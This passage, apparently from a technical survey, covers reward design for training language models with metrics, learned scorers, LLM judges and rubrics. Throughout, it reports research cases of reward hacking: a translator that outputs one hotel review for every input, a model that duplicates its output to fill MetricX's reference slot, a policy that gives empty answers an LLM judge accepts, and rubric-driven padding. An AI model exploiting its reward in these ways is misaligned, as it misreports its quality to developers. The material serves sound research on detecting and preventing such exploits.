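The exact-match reward averaged about 0 at the end of training, so the model almost never reproduced an accepted patch. It mainly learned to avoid the −1 for bad formatting, and this alone seems to have raised the share of bugs fixed from 5.4% to 29.0%. Rewarding similarity added another 5.8 points, or 29 more bugs out of 500. That gain is worthwhile, but it comes from one training run with each reward and is much smaller than the 29.4-point difference between the untrained model and the one trained on similarity.

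The similarity reward also did better than fine-tuning here, and it did so again in a complete system that generated many patches and used tests to choose among them, scoring 41.0% compared with 36.2%. This is not a clean comparison, because the fine-tuned model had learned from a different mixture of data, including reasoning that the original Llama model had generated. But it points to one advantage of an overlap reward, which is that it scores only the patch. The model learns to imitate the developers' code but can reason its own way to it, whereas fine-tuning also trains it to copy any reasoning in the examples.

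Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage fixes that work equally well but look different. Suppose the accepted patch contains the line "if count >= limit:". The equivalent line "if not count < limit:" has a similarity of 0.82, while "if count > limit:", which gives the wrong result when the two numbers are equal, has a similarity of 0.97.

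## Do embedding-based and learned similarity scores fix the problem?

Overlap scores are low for correct outputs that use unexpected words. Researchers have tried to avoid this by using neural networks to compare meanings. The resulting scores account for synonyms and often match human judgments better than BLEU does. But models trained on them have learned to write in the wrong language, to invent content and, in one case, to translate hundreds of unrelated sentences as the same hotel review.

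### Matching vectors and predicting ratings

BERTScore gives credit for similar words as well as identical ones. A language model turns each token of the output and the reference into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. The software measures the similarity between every output token and every reference token, and keeps the best match for each. Then

precision = average best match over the output's tokens

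recall = average best match over the reference's tokens

and the usual BERTScore is the harmonic mean of the two. If identical words had a similarity of 1 and all others 0, this would be token F1 without the limit on repeated words.

BLEURT and COMET are language models fine-tuned to predict the ratings that people gave to translations. Each score is a predicted rating, with no matching step. Two related metrics, COMETKiwi and MetricX, can score a translation without a reference.

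| Score | What it reads | How it produces a number |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Output and reference | Matches token vectors |
| BLEURT | Output and reference | Predicts a human rating |
| COMET | Source, output and reference | Predicts a human rating |
| COMETKiwi | Source and output | Predicts a human rating |
| MetricX | Source and output, with or without a reference | Predicts a human rating |

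### Errors that remain

Vector matching largely solves the synonym problem. BERTScore can give credit for "inadequate" when the reference has "insufficient", an example from *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a project that trained a model to review scientific papers. Vector matching has more trouble catching wrong words that resemble the right ones.

The earlier mistranslation of "We don't speak Italian" as "I don't speak Spanish!" has a token F1 of 0.5. If "I" and "We" have a similarity of 0.8, as do "Spanish" and "Italian", and the other words match perfectly, its BERTScore is 0.9. The wrong names and numbers in an answer are usually of the same kind as the right ones, so vector matching tends to give them partial credit where word matching gives none. For example, "Paris" would get some credit when the reference is "Vienna".

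Negation errors are no easier to detect. Suppose the reference is "The drug is safe" and the output is "The drug is not safe". If the best match for "not" has a similarity of 0.5 and the other vectors stay the same, BERTScore is 0.95, while token F1 is 0.86. In practice, "not" also changes the vectors of nearby words, which lowers the score by an amount that depends on the language model. A metric trained to predict ratings can learn to penalise negation errors heavily, but only if its training data contain enough of them.

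### BERTScore against a judge

BERTScore has a mixed record as a reward. In the chatbot studies, it did as well as BLEU when the references were good but lowered quality when they were poor. Activation verbalisation tries to put into words the content of activations, the internal vectors a language model computes when it reads a text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared BERTScore with an LLM judge on one such task, in which a model was trained to reconstruct a short text from a single activation.

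To measure how much information survived, they had a second model answer two questions from the reconstruction alone, one about the gist and one about a detail. A judge then scored the answers against the original text. For training, they ran one round of DPO on pairs chosen from eight reconstructions of each text. The table shows the results of using different scores to choose the pairs.

| Score used to choose pairs | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
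|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Judge's gist score | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Judge's detail score | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on the judge's scores preserved more information, according to the judge, even though BERTScore fell. Training on BERTScore improved nothing, including BERTScore itself. The experiment therefore shows that BERTScore was a poor guide for choosing pairs, but it doesn't show what a model would write if it had learned to get a high BERTScore.

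Qwen3-32B supplied both the judge's training scores and the test scores, which probably exaggerates the judge's advantage. In a rule-based check, the F1 for names and numbers shared with the original fell from 0.232 to 0.201 after training on the gist score.

A test with a different judge, GPT-4.1 mini, showed a similar trade-off. Zhao and colleagues trained a larger model for four rounds on a mixture of the judge's scores and the F1 for names and numbers. The model became better at conveying what a harmful request was asking for (from 0.64 to 0.77). But on summaries of patients' medical notes, the share of correct ages fell from 49% to 27%. The share of correct sexes fell from 96% to 70%, which is what the answering model achieved without any text.

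### The hotel review that fits every reference

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained small translation systems separately on several metrics to see what each rewarded. Training an English-to-German system on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, but its BLEU score fell to zero and its COMET score became negative. The system had learned to produce garbled German praise for a hotel's location and staff, whatever the source sentence. Two nearly identical versions of this praise made up 1,075 of its 3,003 test translations.

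BLEURT scored the review highly against any reference, giving it 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a". Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation data, which made such sentences easy for the system to produce. They suspect similar data also affected BLEURT's training. The problem depended on the language, since training on BLEURT caused no such collapse in translation into English.

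BARTScore, which uses a language model's probabilities to score text, had a similar flaw. One system trained on it wrote "Mallorca!" repeatedly. Using only the recall version, the researchers found endings that could be added to a correct translation without lowering its score, much as extra words never lower a containment score.

Training on BERTScore was much safer. It raised BERTScore and BLEU by 0.7% each and COMET by 4.6%, then soon stopped having any effect. The matching step may explain this, because an output scores well only if its tokens resemble those of the particular reference. A network that predicts ratings has no such constraint. Training on COMET did not cause a collapse either, but it lowered BLEU by 15%. That could reflect freer wording or worse translations, and it is impossible to tell which from automatic scores alone.

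### Training language models to translate

*MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared BLEU and COMETKiwi as GRPO rewards for Qwen2.5 base models. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's English-to-Chinese results. XCOMET is another learned metric from the COMET family.

| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 15.90 | 52.05 | 67.13 |
| BLEU | 33.70 | 60.58 | 65.67 |
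| COMETKiwi | 24.32 | 69.75 | 76.92 |
| BLEU + COMETKiwi | 36.27 | 65.05 | 72.10 |

Training on the BLEU reward more than doubled BLEU but slightly lowered XCOMET. For the 7-billion-parameter model translating from Chinese to English, it lowered both learned metrics by about three points. Training on the sum of the BLEU and COMETKiwi rewards gave a higher BLEU than training on BLEU alone, so the smaller model evidently learned something from the COMETKiwi reward that BLEU also measures.

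COMETKiwi on its own raised BLEU too, but Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, report that BLEU fell rapidly when they trained on a COMET-type metric alone. They blame vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. When they rewarded the sum of BLEU and COMET, both scores rose. Feng and colleagues started from a model that translated poorly, so almost any sensible reward could have improved its BLEU at first.

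*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest failure. The researchers wanted to improve translation between many languages without reference translations, so they used MetricX to compare each output with only its source. MetricX measures whether two texts mean the same thing, but its score depends little on which language the output is in. For an English sentence that was supposed to be translated into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36 on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (best), and an English paraphrase scored −3.08.

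Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with MetricX as the only reward, then added two corrections. The first gave the minimum reward to any output in the wrong language. The second matched words in the source with words of similar meaning in the output, and rewarded the F1 of the matches. The last two columns of the table are averages for translation into seven languages. SpBLEU is BLEU calculated on pieces of words, and XCOMET here gives wrong-language outputs the lowest possible score.

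| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.7% | 83 | 18.81 | 69.46 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 3.27 | 0.13 |
| MetricX with language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.71 | 72.95 |
| MetricX with language check and word matching | 4.4% | 65 | 20.87 | 72.43 |

The references averaged 62 tokens. With only the language check, the model added material that was not in the source. This model had the highest XCOMET score, but its spBLEU was five points below its starting value. A developer who relied on XCOMET would have chosen the model that padded its translations. The full reward also raised the average rating given by a separate LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, from 57 to 67, so the improvement was not limited to the metrics in the table.

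MetricX can also take a reference as input, which the software places after the translation. In a preliminary run, a much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, learned to exploit this by writing its translation twice in every output, so that the second copy appeared where the reference would normally go.

Reward models built for a single project have similar problems. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, trained one to prefer GPT-4o's subtitle translations to those of a weaker model, which it did 99.5% of the time. When they used it as a reward, the weaker model learned to add content missing from the source. The reward kept rising, but GPT-4o's assessment of the translations improved at first and then got worse. The reward model had learned to tell two particular translators apart, and training soon produced outputs unlike either's. The researchers repeatedly retrained the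 reward model on new outputs and also made it predict BLEU, which they say kept training more stable.

Three of these four groups combined a learned score with BLEU, and Liu and colleagues added a form of word matching. BLEU is a crude measure of quality, but an output must contain the words of one particular reference to score high, and neither a Korean translation nor a hotel review contains them.

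### Testing on the training metric

Learned metrics can also make training look more successful than it was. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it "metric interference" when the same metric, or a related one, is used both to shape a system and to test it. In one experiment, they sampled 20 translations of each sentence and used a metric to choose the best. The table shows average scores for English-to-Chinese translation.

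| Method of choosing | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (most likely word at each step) | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| BLEU | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

COMET scores improved only when COMET was used to choose the translations, and the same was true of BLEURT. A gain of more than one point on COMET would normally mean that people prefer the new system over 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues consider that estimate too high here. When COMET was used to choose among translations that people had rated, COMET scores rose more than the human ratings justified.

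Evaluating with a different learned metric may not help. Choosing translations by COMET score also raised their scores on COMETKiwi and XCOMET, which are metrics with similar designs and training data. LLM judges were affected too. When Prometheus 2 chose among Chinese-English translations, the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while scores on COMET and the character-overlap metric chrF fell.

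These experiments involved choosing outputs and filtering training data, not reinforcement learning. Pombal and colleagues expect weaker interference when a metric is used in training, but the MetricX results show that reinforcement learning can exploit a metric far more than choosing among 20 samples can.

Many papers on trained translators are open to this criticism. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) trained a translation agent on COMET and LLM judges and evaluated it mainly with COMET and LLM scores. The agent scored lower on BLEU than fine-tuned systems, which the paper attributes to BLEU penalizing paraphrase. That explanation may be right, but a lead on the metric used for training is weak evidence for it.

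Whether the paper-reviewing model beats GPT-5.2 depends on the test. Su and colleagues rewarded the model partly with POLAR, a learned score that compares a review with a human one. It scored −0.91 on POLAR, ahead of GPT-5.2 at −2.05. On a second similarity score, not used in training, it improved from 0.79 to 0.90 but remained behind GPT-5.2 at 0.95. The training appears to have worked, but POLAR overstated the result.

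### Rewarding the probability of the reference

Another approach avoids comparing texts altogether. The model writes out its reasoning, and the software then calculates how likely the model would be to give the reference as its answer:

reward = probability of the reference, given the question and the reasoning

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduced this reward under the name VeriFree. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward equals the average exact-match score the model would get by sampling many answers after the same reasoning. It is less noisy than scoring one sampled answer, and it can provide a signal even when every sampled answer would be wrong. But it still favors the reference's wording, as exact match does.

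Long references cause a more serious problem, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a seven-token answer has a probability of 0.21, and a 200-token answer has a probability of about 4 × 10^-20. *RLPR* (2025) notes that VeriFree was limited to answers of fewer than seven tokens, and averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them.

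Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested these versions and another that uses the logarithm of the probability. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so making one token twice as likely adds the same amount to the reward however long the answer is. It also changes which probabilities the reward favours. In the earlier city example, where Vienna had a 40% chance, Paris 30% and London 20%, the plain probability reward is highest on average if the model becomes certain of Vienna, whereas the log-probability reward is highest if the model keeps those probabilities. This is because the log-probability reward heavily penalises giving almost no probability to an answer that turns out to be the reference.

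The experiments fit this. On mathematics problems with short answers, all the probability-based rewards did slightly better than a right-or-wrong reward. But models trained on plain probability or right-or-wrong rewards gave the reference answers much lower probabilities overall than fine-tuned models did. Training on the log-probability reward avoided this. On long answers and proofs, the models learned nothing from the plain probability reward, and only the log-probability reward worked in every setting.

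Even there, it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on the references, and the models almost stopped reasoning. Part of each update reinforces reasoning that made the reference likely, and the rest directly raises the probability of the reference, as fine-tuning does. When the models produce almost no reasoning, the update is mostly fine-tuning. Rewarding longer reasoning or adding a KL penalty preserved the reasoning but made the results worse.

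*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) scores a model's answer by how likely the model is to produce the reference after giving that answer. This could give credit to "USA" when the reference is "United States", since a model that has just written "USA" should assign a high probability to "United States" as an alternative. It might also reward "Vienna or Paris" when the reference is just one of those cities, because the answer makes both likely.

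A separate model can supply the probabilities too. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model at LinkedIn to summarise members' profiles and job searches. A larger model read each summary and predicted whether the member would apply for a job, and its log-probabilities for "yes" and "no" were one version of the reward. Without a length limit, the summaries grew so quickly that the researchers stopped the run early. They explain that longer text is more likely to include something that raises the score, as with ROUGE recall. A length penalty kept the summaries to about 150 tokens.

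### Two fields with the same problem

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that researchers who build evaluation metrics and those who build reward models are solving the same problem without learning from each other. Both want to score text as people would, and both keep finding that their scorers respond to irrelevant features that a trained model can exploit. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, less than 10% of citations were between the two fields. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, compared their reward model with ROUGE but not with the learned metrics that already existed.

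To show the consequences of this, Gehrmann used a translation test designed for reward models, in which the scorer must pick the translation that people rated higher. Its creators had concluded that the hard examples called for more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried a translation metric. Gehrmann tried COMETKiwi, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on the hard examples.

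| Scorer | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| COMETKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

COMETKiwi beat both large models on translation into Chinese and nearly matched the better one on translation into German, but it did badly on translation into English. Every score is a whole number, so there may have been only about 100 examples per direction, and small differences could be chance. The test supports Gehrmann's argument that reward-model researchers should try existing metrics. But it used finished translations that nobody had optimised against COMETKiwi, so it doesn't show whether the metric would stay accurate if used as a reward.

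## Are LLM judges a better reward, and what do they teach instead?

An LLM judge can accept a correct answer that shares no words with the reference. What it can check depends on its prompt. Some judges receive a question, a model's answer and a reference answer, and decide whether the two answers mean the same thing. Such a judge should accept "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" as the author of *Frankenstein* and reject "Percy Shelley". For tasks without a single right answer, a judge can grade the output against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A judge can also rate an output or pick the better of two without a reference or a rubric.

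In training, a judge with a reference has the fairly simple task of checking an answer against it, so a wrong answer earns a reward only if the judge makes a mistake. Without a reference or rubric, the reward depends on whatever features of a text the judge tends to score highly.

### The same search agent with two rewards

Wan and colleagues compared token F1 with an LLM judge as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter search agent, keeping everything else the same. The judge, a cheap Google model called Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gave a reward of 1 if it judged that the answer agreed with the reference, and 0 otherwise. A stronger judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the agents' answers to 1,176 test questions from ten datasets. The curves average three training runs for each reward.

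The agent trained on the judge's verdicts did much better, although the paper shows this only as learning curves and gives no figure for the gain. The best agent in the paper answered 71.1% of questions correctly, compared with 61.4% for the one trained on F1, but it also had a different training algorithm, better training questions and a chance to recover from errors during the test. Recovering from errors added 1.2 points, and the judge accounts for only part of the other 8.5.

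Wan and colleagues also list answers on which F1 and Gemini disagreed:

| Question | Reference | Output | Correct? | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was the composer born? | 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | no | 0.67 |
| Who illustrated the Oz book? | Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | no | 0.67 |
| What was the island's population in 2020? | 56000 | 56,000 | yes | 0 |
| Which stanza? | 2 | Second | yes | 0 |
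| Who did Ares side with? | the Trojan side | Trojans | yes | 0 |
| Who won the 2015 BAFTA for best actor? | eddieredmayne | Eddie Redmayne | yes | 0 |

In another case, F1 gave full marks to ℤ₂, a group with two elements, when the reference was 2ℤ, the even integers. Better software would prevent some of these errors. The usual normalisation would make "56,000" and "56000" identical, so the software in this study must have handled the comma differently. But no simple rule would both match "Trojans" with "the Trojan side" and separate "Lauren" from "Laurel".

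The training judge was accurate enough to avoid most such errors. It agreed with the stronger judge on 97.62% of 1,176 answers. The researchers examined the 28 disagreements and found that the training judge was wrong in 15 and the stronger judge in 13. The training judge had accepted a wrong answer in only four of its 15 errors.

Both judges were Gemini models, so they may share errors that this comparison cannot reveal. An agent trained with one might then score too high with the other, a case of the metric interference described in the previous section. Two checks reduce this concern. The researchers read 100 of the stronger judge's verdicts and found strong agreement with their own, although they do not specify whether these included answers from the agent trained on verdicts. They also trained an agent with OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano as the judge and saw no clear difference in the results.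 That agent should have done worse if the gain had come from learning to exploit Gemini's errors.

The judge did better than F1 even though it gave no partial credit. If it gives all eight answers to a question the same verdict, the model learns nothing from them, as with exact match. The researchers later reduced this problem by sampling 256 answers to each question and keeping only questions with a success rate between 2.5% and 50% (10% for their harder dataset). They also tried a small bonus for giving a final answer even if the judge marked it wrong. It had almost no effect, whereas a similar bonus had greatly reduced missing answers in the much smaller agent that Jayadas and colleagues trained.

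Switching to a judge did not remove the incentive to guess, because "I don't know" and a wrong answer both still earned 0. A judge's instructions determine how it treats an answer like "Vienna or Paris", and the paper does not report how often its agents listed several candidates.

A judge that relies on reference answers also repeats their mistakes. For a question about where in Thailand the film *The Beach* was shot, the reference gives only the island of Koh Phi Phi, although the crew also filmed in Phuket and Bangkok. A judge that follows the reference would reject "Phuket". When the researchers later used Gemini 2.5 Pro to screen their original training questions for ambiguity, wrong references and similar faults, the screening removed 62% of them.

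All of these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model answering questions that have short, definite answers. Wan and colleagues note that open-ended research questions would be much harder to judge.

### Checking answers in mathematics

Most math exercises have one answer, but it can be written in many forms, such as 0.5π and 90° for the same angle. String matching can therefore reject a correct answer, so developers use rule-based checkers, which parse two expressions and test whether they are equal.

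*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled each answer correct or incorrect, and its labels closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers. They rejected up to 22% of correct answers on the hardest dataset and more than 40% on a set of general science questions.

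The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only strong models can solve, which tend to have more complicated answers. A checker that works well at the start of training could therefore become less reliable as the model improves.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using either a rule-based checker alone or the same checker followed by a small language model that judged only the answers the rules had rejected. One judge was an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and another was the same model fine-tuned on examples of checking answers. The table gives the average score of each run's best checkpoint on six mathematics benchmarks.

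| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 |
| Rules, then off-the-shelf judge | 57.3 |
| Rules, then fine-tuned judge | 55.6 |

Adding the off-the-shelf judge raised the score by 2.3 points, and longer training with the rules alone did not close the gap. Before the policy was trained, the fine-tuned judge had looked better than the off-the-shelf one. It recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, compared with 49%, and it was also right more often when it accepted an answer. But after about 450 training iterations, its rewards jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell steeply, because the policy had learned to give empty answers that the judge accepted. Benchmark performance then collapsed, which the table does not show because it uses the best checkpoint.

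The off-the-shelf judge had similar weaknesses, and Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find them. One training run in which the policy doesn't exploit the judge is therefore limited evidence that the judge is safe to use with a stronger policy.

A judge called xVerify held up better. It gives its verdict directly, whereas the other two first write out their reasoning, and text in an answer can influence that reasoning. Throughout a training run with xVerify, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of what GPT-4o would have given, and there was no late collapse. The researchers recommend judges of this type for training, though their evidence from training comes from a single run.

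Rule-based checkers have more trouble when the answer is a matrix, a set or a long formula. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) show a checker rejecting −4in when the reference was −4ni, because the order of the factors and the notation for *i* were different. It also rejected a correct infinite product because its index was *m* instead of *n*.

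To compare this checker with OpenAI's o3 as a judge, Aggarwal and colleagues collected 200 answers on which the two disagreed, half accepted only by the checker and half only by o3. Two people marked each answer and gave the same verdict on 168 of them. O3 was right on 94% of those 168.

The checker both rejected correct answers and accepted wrong ones. People marked 93 of the 168 answers as wrong, and o3 made only ten errors, so the checker must have accepted at least 83 wrong answers. The researchers balanced the two types of disagreement, so this doesn't show how common such errors are. But it suggests that the near-perfect record of rule-based checkers on simpler answers may not carry over to complicated ones.

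Aggarwal and colleagues also trained models with a judge that compared several of the model's solutions with one another, without a reference answer. They first trained the judge on problems with known answers, using solutions written by the model it would later grade. On mathematics and physics problems, this reward gave better results than a rule-based checker or an ordinary reward model. It also worked better than prompting a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to act as the judge.

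### Grading against a rubric

Stories and medical advice have no single correct answer for a judge to compare with. Developers can instead write a rubric and have a judge check each criterion. *Rubric Dropout* describes the usual reward:

reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all the criteria

Scoring with a rubric resembles ROUGE recall, with criteria in place of the reference's words. If every criterion requires something to be present, adding text can satisfy another criterion but rarely undoes one the output already meets. The highest-scoring output under such a rubric is therefore long and covers everything the rubric might include.

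*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this problem in practice. Some of the apparent gains from training came from a weak judge giving credit for criteria that stronger judges marked as unmet. But the problem remained when strong judges applied the rubric correctly. They scored the trained model's responses above the starting model's when using the rubric, but preferred the starting model when comparing overall quality without it. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalised verbosity, factual errors and irrelevant material.

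A judge's own biases add to this. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + random error

The bias term covers features such as length and flattery. If the outputs in a GRPO group are about equally good, differences in bias and random error determine which ones the update reinforces. The random errors tend to cancel out over many updates, but the bias favors the same features each time.

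In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, to write short stories, with a judge scoring each story against a fixed rubric. The training reward rose steadily, but the model's win rate against its untrained version stopped improving after a few hundred steps. The stories became more repetitive, and a few contained fragments of text in other languages.

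They then changed two things. First, their judge, a frozen copy of the untrained model, compared stories in pairs, and each story's reward was the share of the other stories in its group that it beat. Second, the rubric started with one criterion and gained another every 100 steps, with the newest always carrying half the weight. The table shows win rates against the untrained model, judged by GPT-5.2, and a score for repeated word sequences, where lower is better.

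| Training | Win rate | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.51 |
| Fixed rubric, scored individually | 57.5% | 13.58 |
| Fixed rubric with criteria dropped at random | 65.7% | – |
| Fixed rubric, compared in pairs | 69.6% | – |
| Growing rubric, scored individually | 55.7% | – |
| Growing rubric, compared in pairs | 73.9% | 7.52 |

Ordinary rubric rewards raised the repetition score by 18%, while the new method cut it by 35%. Most of the new method's higher win rate comes from comparing stories in pairs, since the growing rubric did not help without those comparisons. But the table has no repetition scores for the intermediate versions, so we can't tell which change made the stories less repetitive.

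Three professional annotators also compared the new model's stories with the untrained model's. Each judged 500 pairs, and they preferred the new model's story 70.5% of the time. They did not rate stories from the model trained on the fixed rubric.

The growing rubric was meant to stop the model from overfitting to any one criterion. When Motwani and colleagues trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, the model kept getting better at it, but the overall quality of its stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell. The growing rubric helped more with health questions, where it produced most of the method's improvement even when the judge scored answers individually. This may be because criteria such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects are easier to score consistently than the quality of a plot.

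Their analysis also gives conditions for a judge to be useful. Suppose a judge picks the better of two outputs from the same model. If its accuracy is the same for every pair, the average gain in quality over a single output is

gain = average quality difference between two outputs × (judge's accuracy − 1/2)

If the outputs differ by 0.2 on average and the judge is right 75% of the time, the gain is 0.05. In an idealised version of training, the improvement from a small update is proportional to this gain. Learning therefore stops if all the outputs become equally good or the judge can no longer tell which is better. If training leads the model to outputs that exploit the judge's errors, its accuracy can fall below 50%, and further updates then make the outputs worse.

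*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a simpler fix. At each step, the method randomly removes some criteria and scores all outputs for a prompt on the rest, so a model has less to gain from a template written to satisfy the whole rubric. This adds no judge calls. When Motwani and colleagues tried a version of it, the win rate in the table was eight points higher than with the fixed rubric, but on another set of writing prompts it fell from 61.1% to 55.4%.

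### Long answers, favourite words and missing caveats

Without a reference or a rubric, little restrains a scorer's preferences about style. In their review, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list length, formatting and an authoritative tone among the features that training can amplify. They argue that AI judges pass on their own biases, just as reward models pass on those of human raters. In the ROUGE-L study, the reward model had encouraged very long answers, which GPT-4 favoured but people did not. Using GPT-4 as the reward might therefore also have taught the model to write very long answers.

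In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tracked how several such habits spread. They trained models with about 35 billion parameters to write either stories or a counsellor's replies to patients. In both cases, the main reward came from a reward model trained on human preferences, not from an LLM judge.

Training on the reward model alone led the counselling model to begin about 60% of its replies with "Okay", which it had almost never done before. Its replies became longer and often ended with a question that offered the patient two options. The story model put the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. This resembles the spread of "silver" in Prime Intellect's experiment, except that nobody had chosen "galactic". The habits also appeared in the models' reasoning, which the reward model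 did not score. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

An "Okay" at the start of one reply does no harm, and a reward model that scores replies separately cannot detect that most of them begin the same way. Baldo and colleagues therefore had a large language model look for patterns across many outputs. Every five steps, it read 32 outputs with their scores and could add one description of an unwanted habit to a list. A smaller LLM judge then checked every new output against the list:

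reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the output

The software removed a habit from the list when the habit stopped appearing in the outputs. The next table compares the two rewards on MindEval, a test of mental health conversations, and on a creative writing benchmark.

| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
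| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the benchmark scores eventually fell while the reward kept rising. The penalties produced better models on both tasks, although the reward model scored those models lower. The language model that wrote the penalties also marked the counselling test, which could have favoured the method. But when a different model, Kimi K3, did the marking, the final gap was slightly larger, 4.06 against 3.54.

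Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs of replies in which the worse one showed a listed habit, then repeated the training. The benchmark scores again rose and then fell, and the policy developed mostly new habits in place of the listed ones.

Learned rewards can also favour unjustified confidence. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, had lawyers prepare careful answers to professional questions, then had a language model rewrite them with particular faults. In one set of about 70 pairs, the rewrite left out appropriate caveats but kept the original's length and structure. On average, eight reward models scored the careful answer higher 60% of the time. Two did so less than half the time, one of them only 21% of the time.

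These were reward models rather than LLM judges, and the researchers did not train a policy on them. But a policy trained on the worst of them would probably learn to drop its caveats. Unlike token F1, a judge that checks only whether the final answer is correct should not penalise caveats.

### String match first, judge second

Judges cost more than string matching, but the difference can be small compared with the rest of the training. Wan and colleagues' training judge cost a fifth as much as the judge they used for testing. A full run needed about 164,000 verdicts (512 answers at each of 320 steps), but each verdict required only a question and two short answers. Their agent already used the same model to read web pages, at up to 20,000 tokens per page. In Huang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, adding the small judge increased training time by 25.7%.

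Comparing outputs in pairs takes many more judge calls than scoring them individually. A group of eight stories contains 28 pairs, so a rubric with 13 criteria requires up to 364 comparisons for each prompt, while scoring each story once against the whole rubric takes eight calls.

Some developers use the LLM judge less often by checking answers against simple rules first. *SearchArt* (2026), which describes a search agent, starts with rules such as exact match and equality of numbers or sets. An answer that passes earns 1. If the rules are inconclusive, an LLM judge compares the answer with the reference and gives a score from 0 to 1. The paper explains that it uses this order because rules are precise and consistent, while judges handle paraphrases, aliases and other languages but give less stable rewards.

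How much judging this saves depends on how often answers pass the first test. With the very small search agent described earlier, a judge would still have had to grade about 95% of answers early in training and 79% late in training. The savings would be larger on mathematics problems that the model usually solves in a standard form. Small judges also sometimes reject obviously correct answers, and a string match prevents that.

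The first test must be strict, because the judge never reviews an answer that passes it. Almost every answer that passes exact match is correct, but containment would give "Mary Shelley or Percy Shelley" the full reward. The wrong formulas that the rule-based checker accepted in Aggarwal and colleagues' study would also earn the reward without reaching the judge.

Running a string match first also doesn't protect the judge from exploitation, because wrong answers fail the match and go to the judge. Huang and colleagues used a design like this, and their policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in the second stage. They advise using rules alone where these recognise nearly all correct answers, and adding a judge otherwise.

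*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) combines a rule-based check, which ties the reward to correctness, with a graded score from a reward model. The graded score lets a group of outputs provide a training signal even when all of them pass the check or all of them fail. But when every answer in a group is correct, only the reward model's preferences separate them, so the trained model can still pick up habits such as writing at length.

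## Is the most accurate scorer also the best reward?

A scorer that agrees well with people on a fixed set of outputs can still be a poor reward, because training changes the outputs and makes those the scorer overrates more common. In Huang and colleagues' study, the fine-tuned judge looked like the better of two until the policy learned to give it empty answers. GRPO also uses only differences in score between outputs for the same prompt, so even a perfect scorer provides no training signal when all of them deserve the same score. Accuracy can be a weak predictor of training results even without reward hacking. In Chang and colleagues' BLEU experiments, the correlation between a reference source's agreement with users and the trained model's results was only 0.34.

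### Three ways to find an answer

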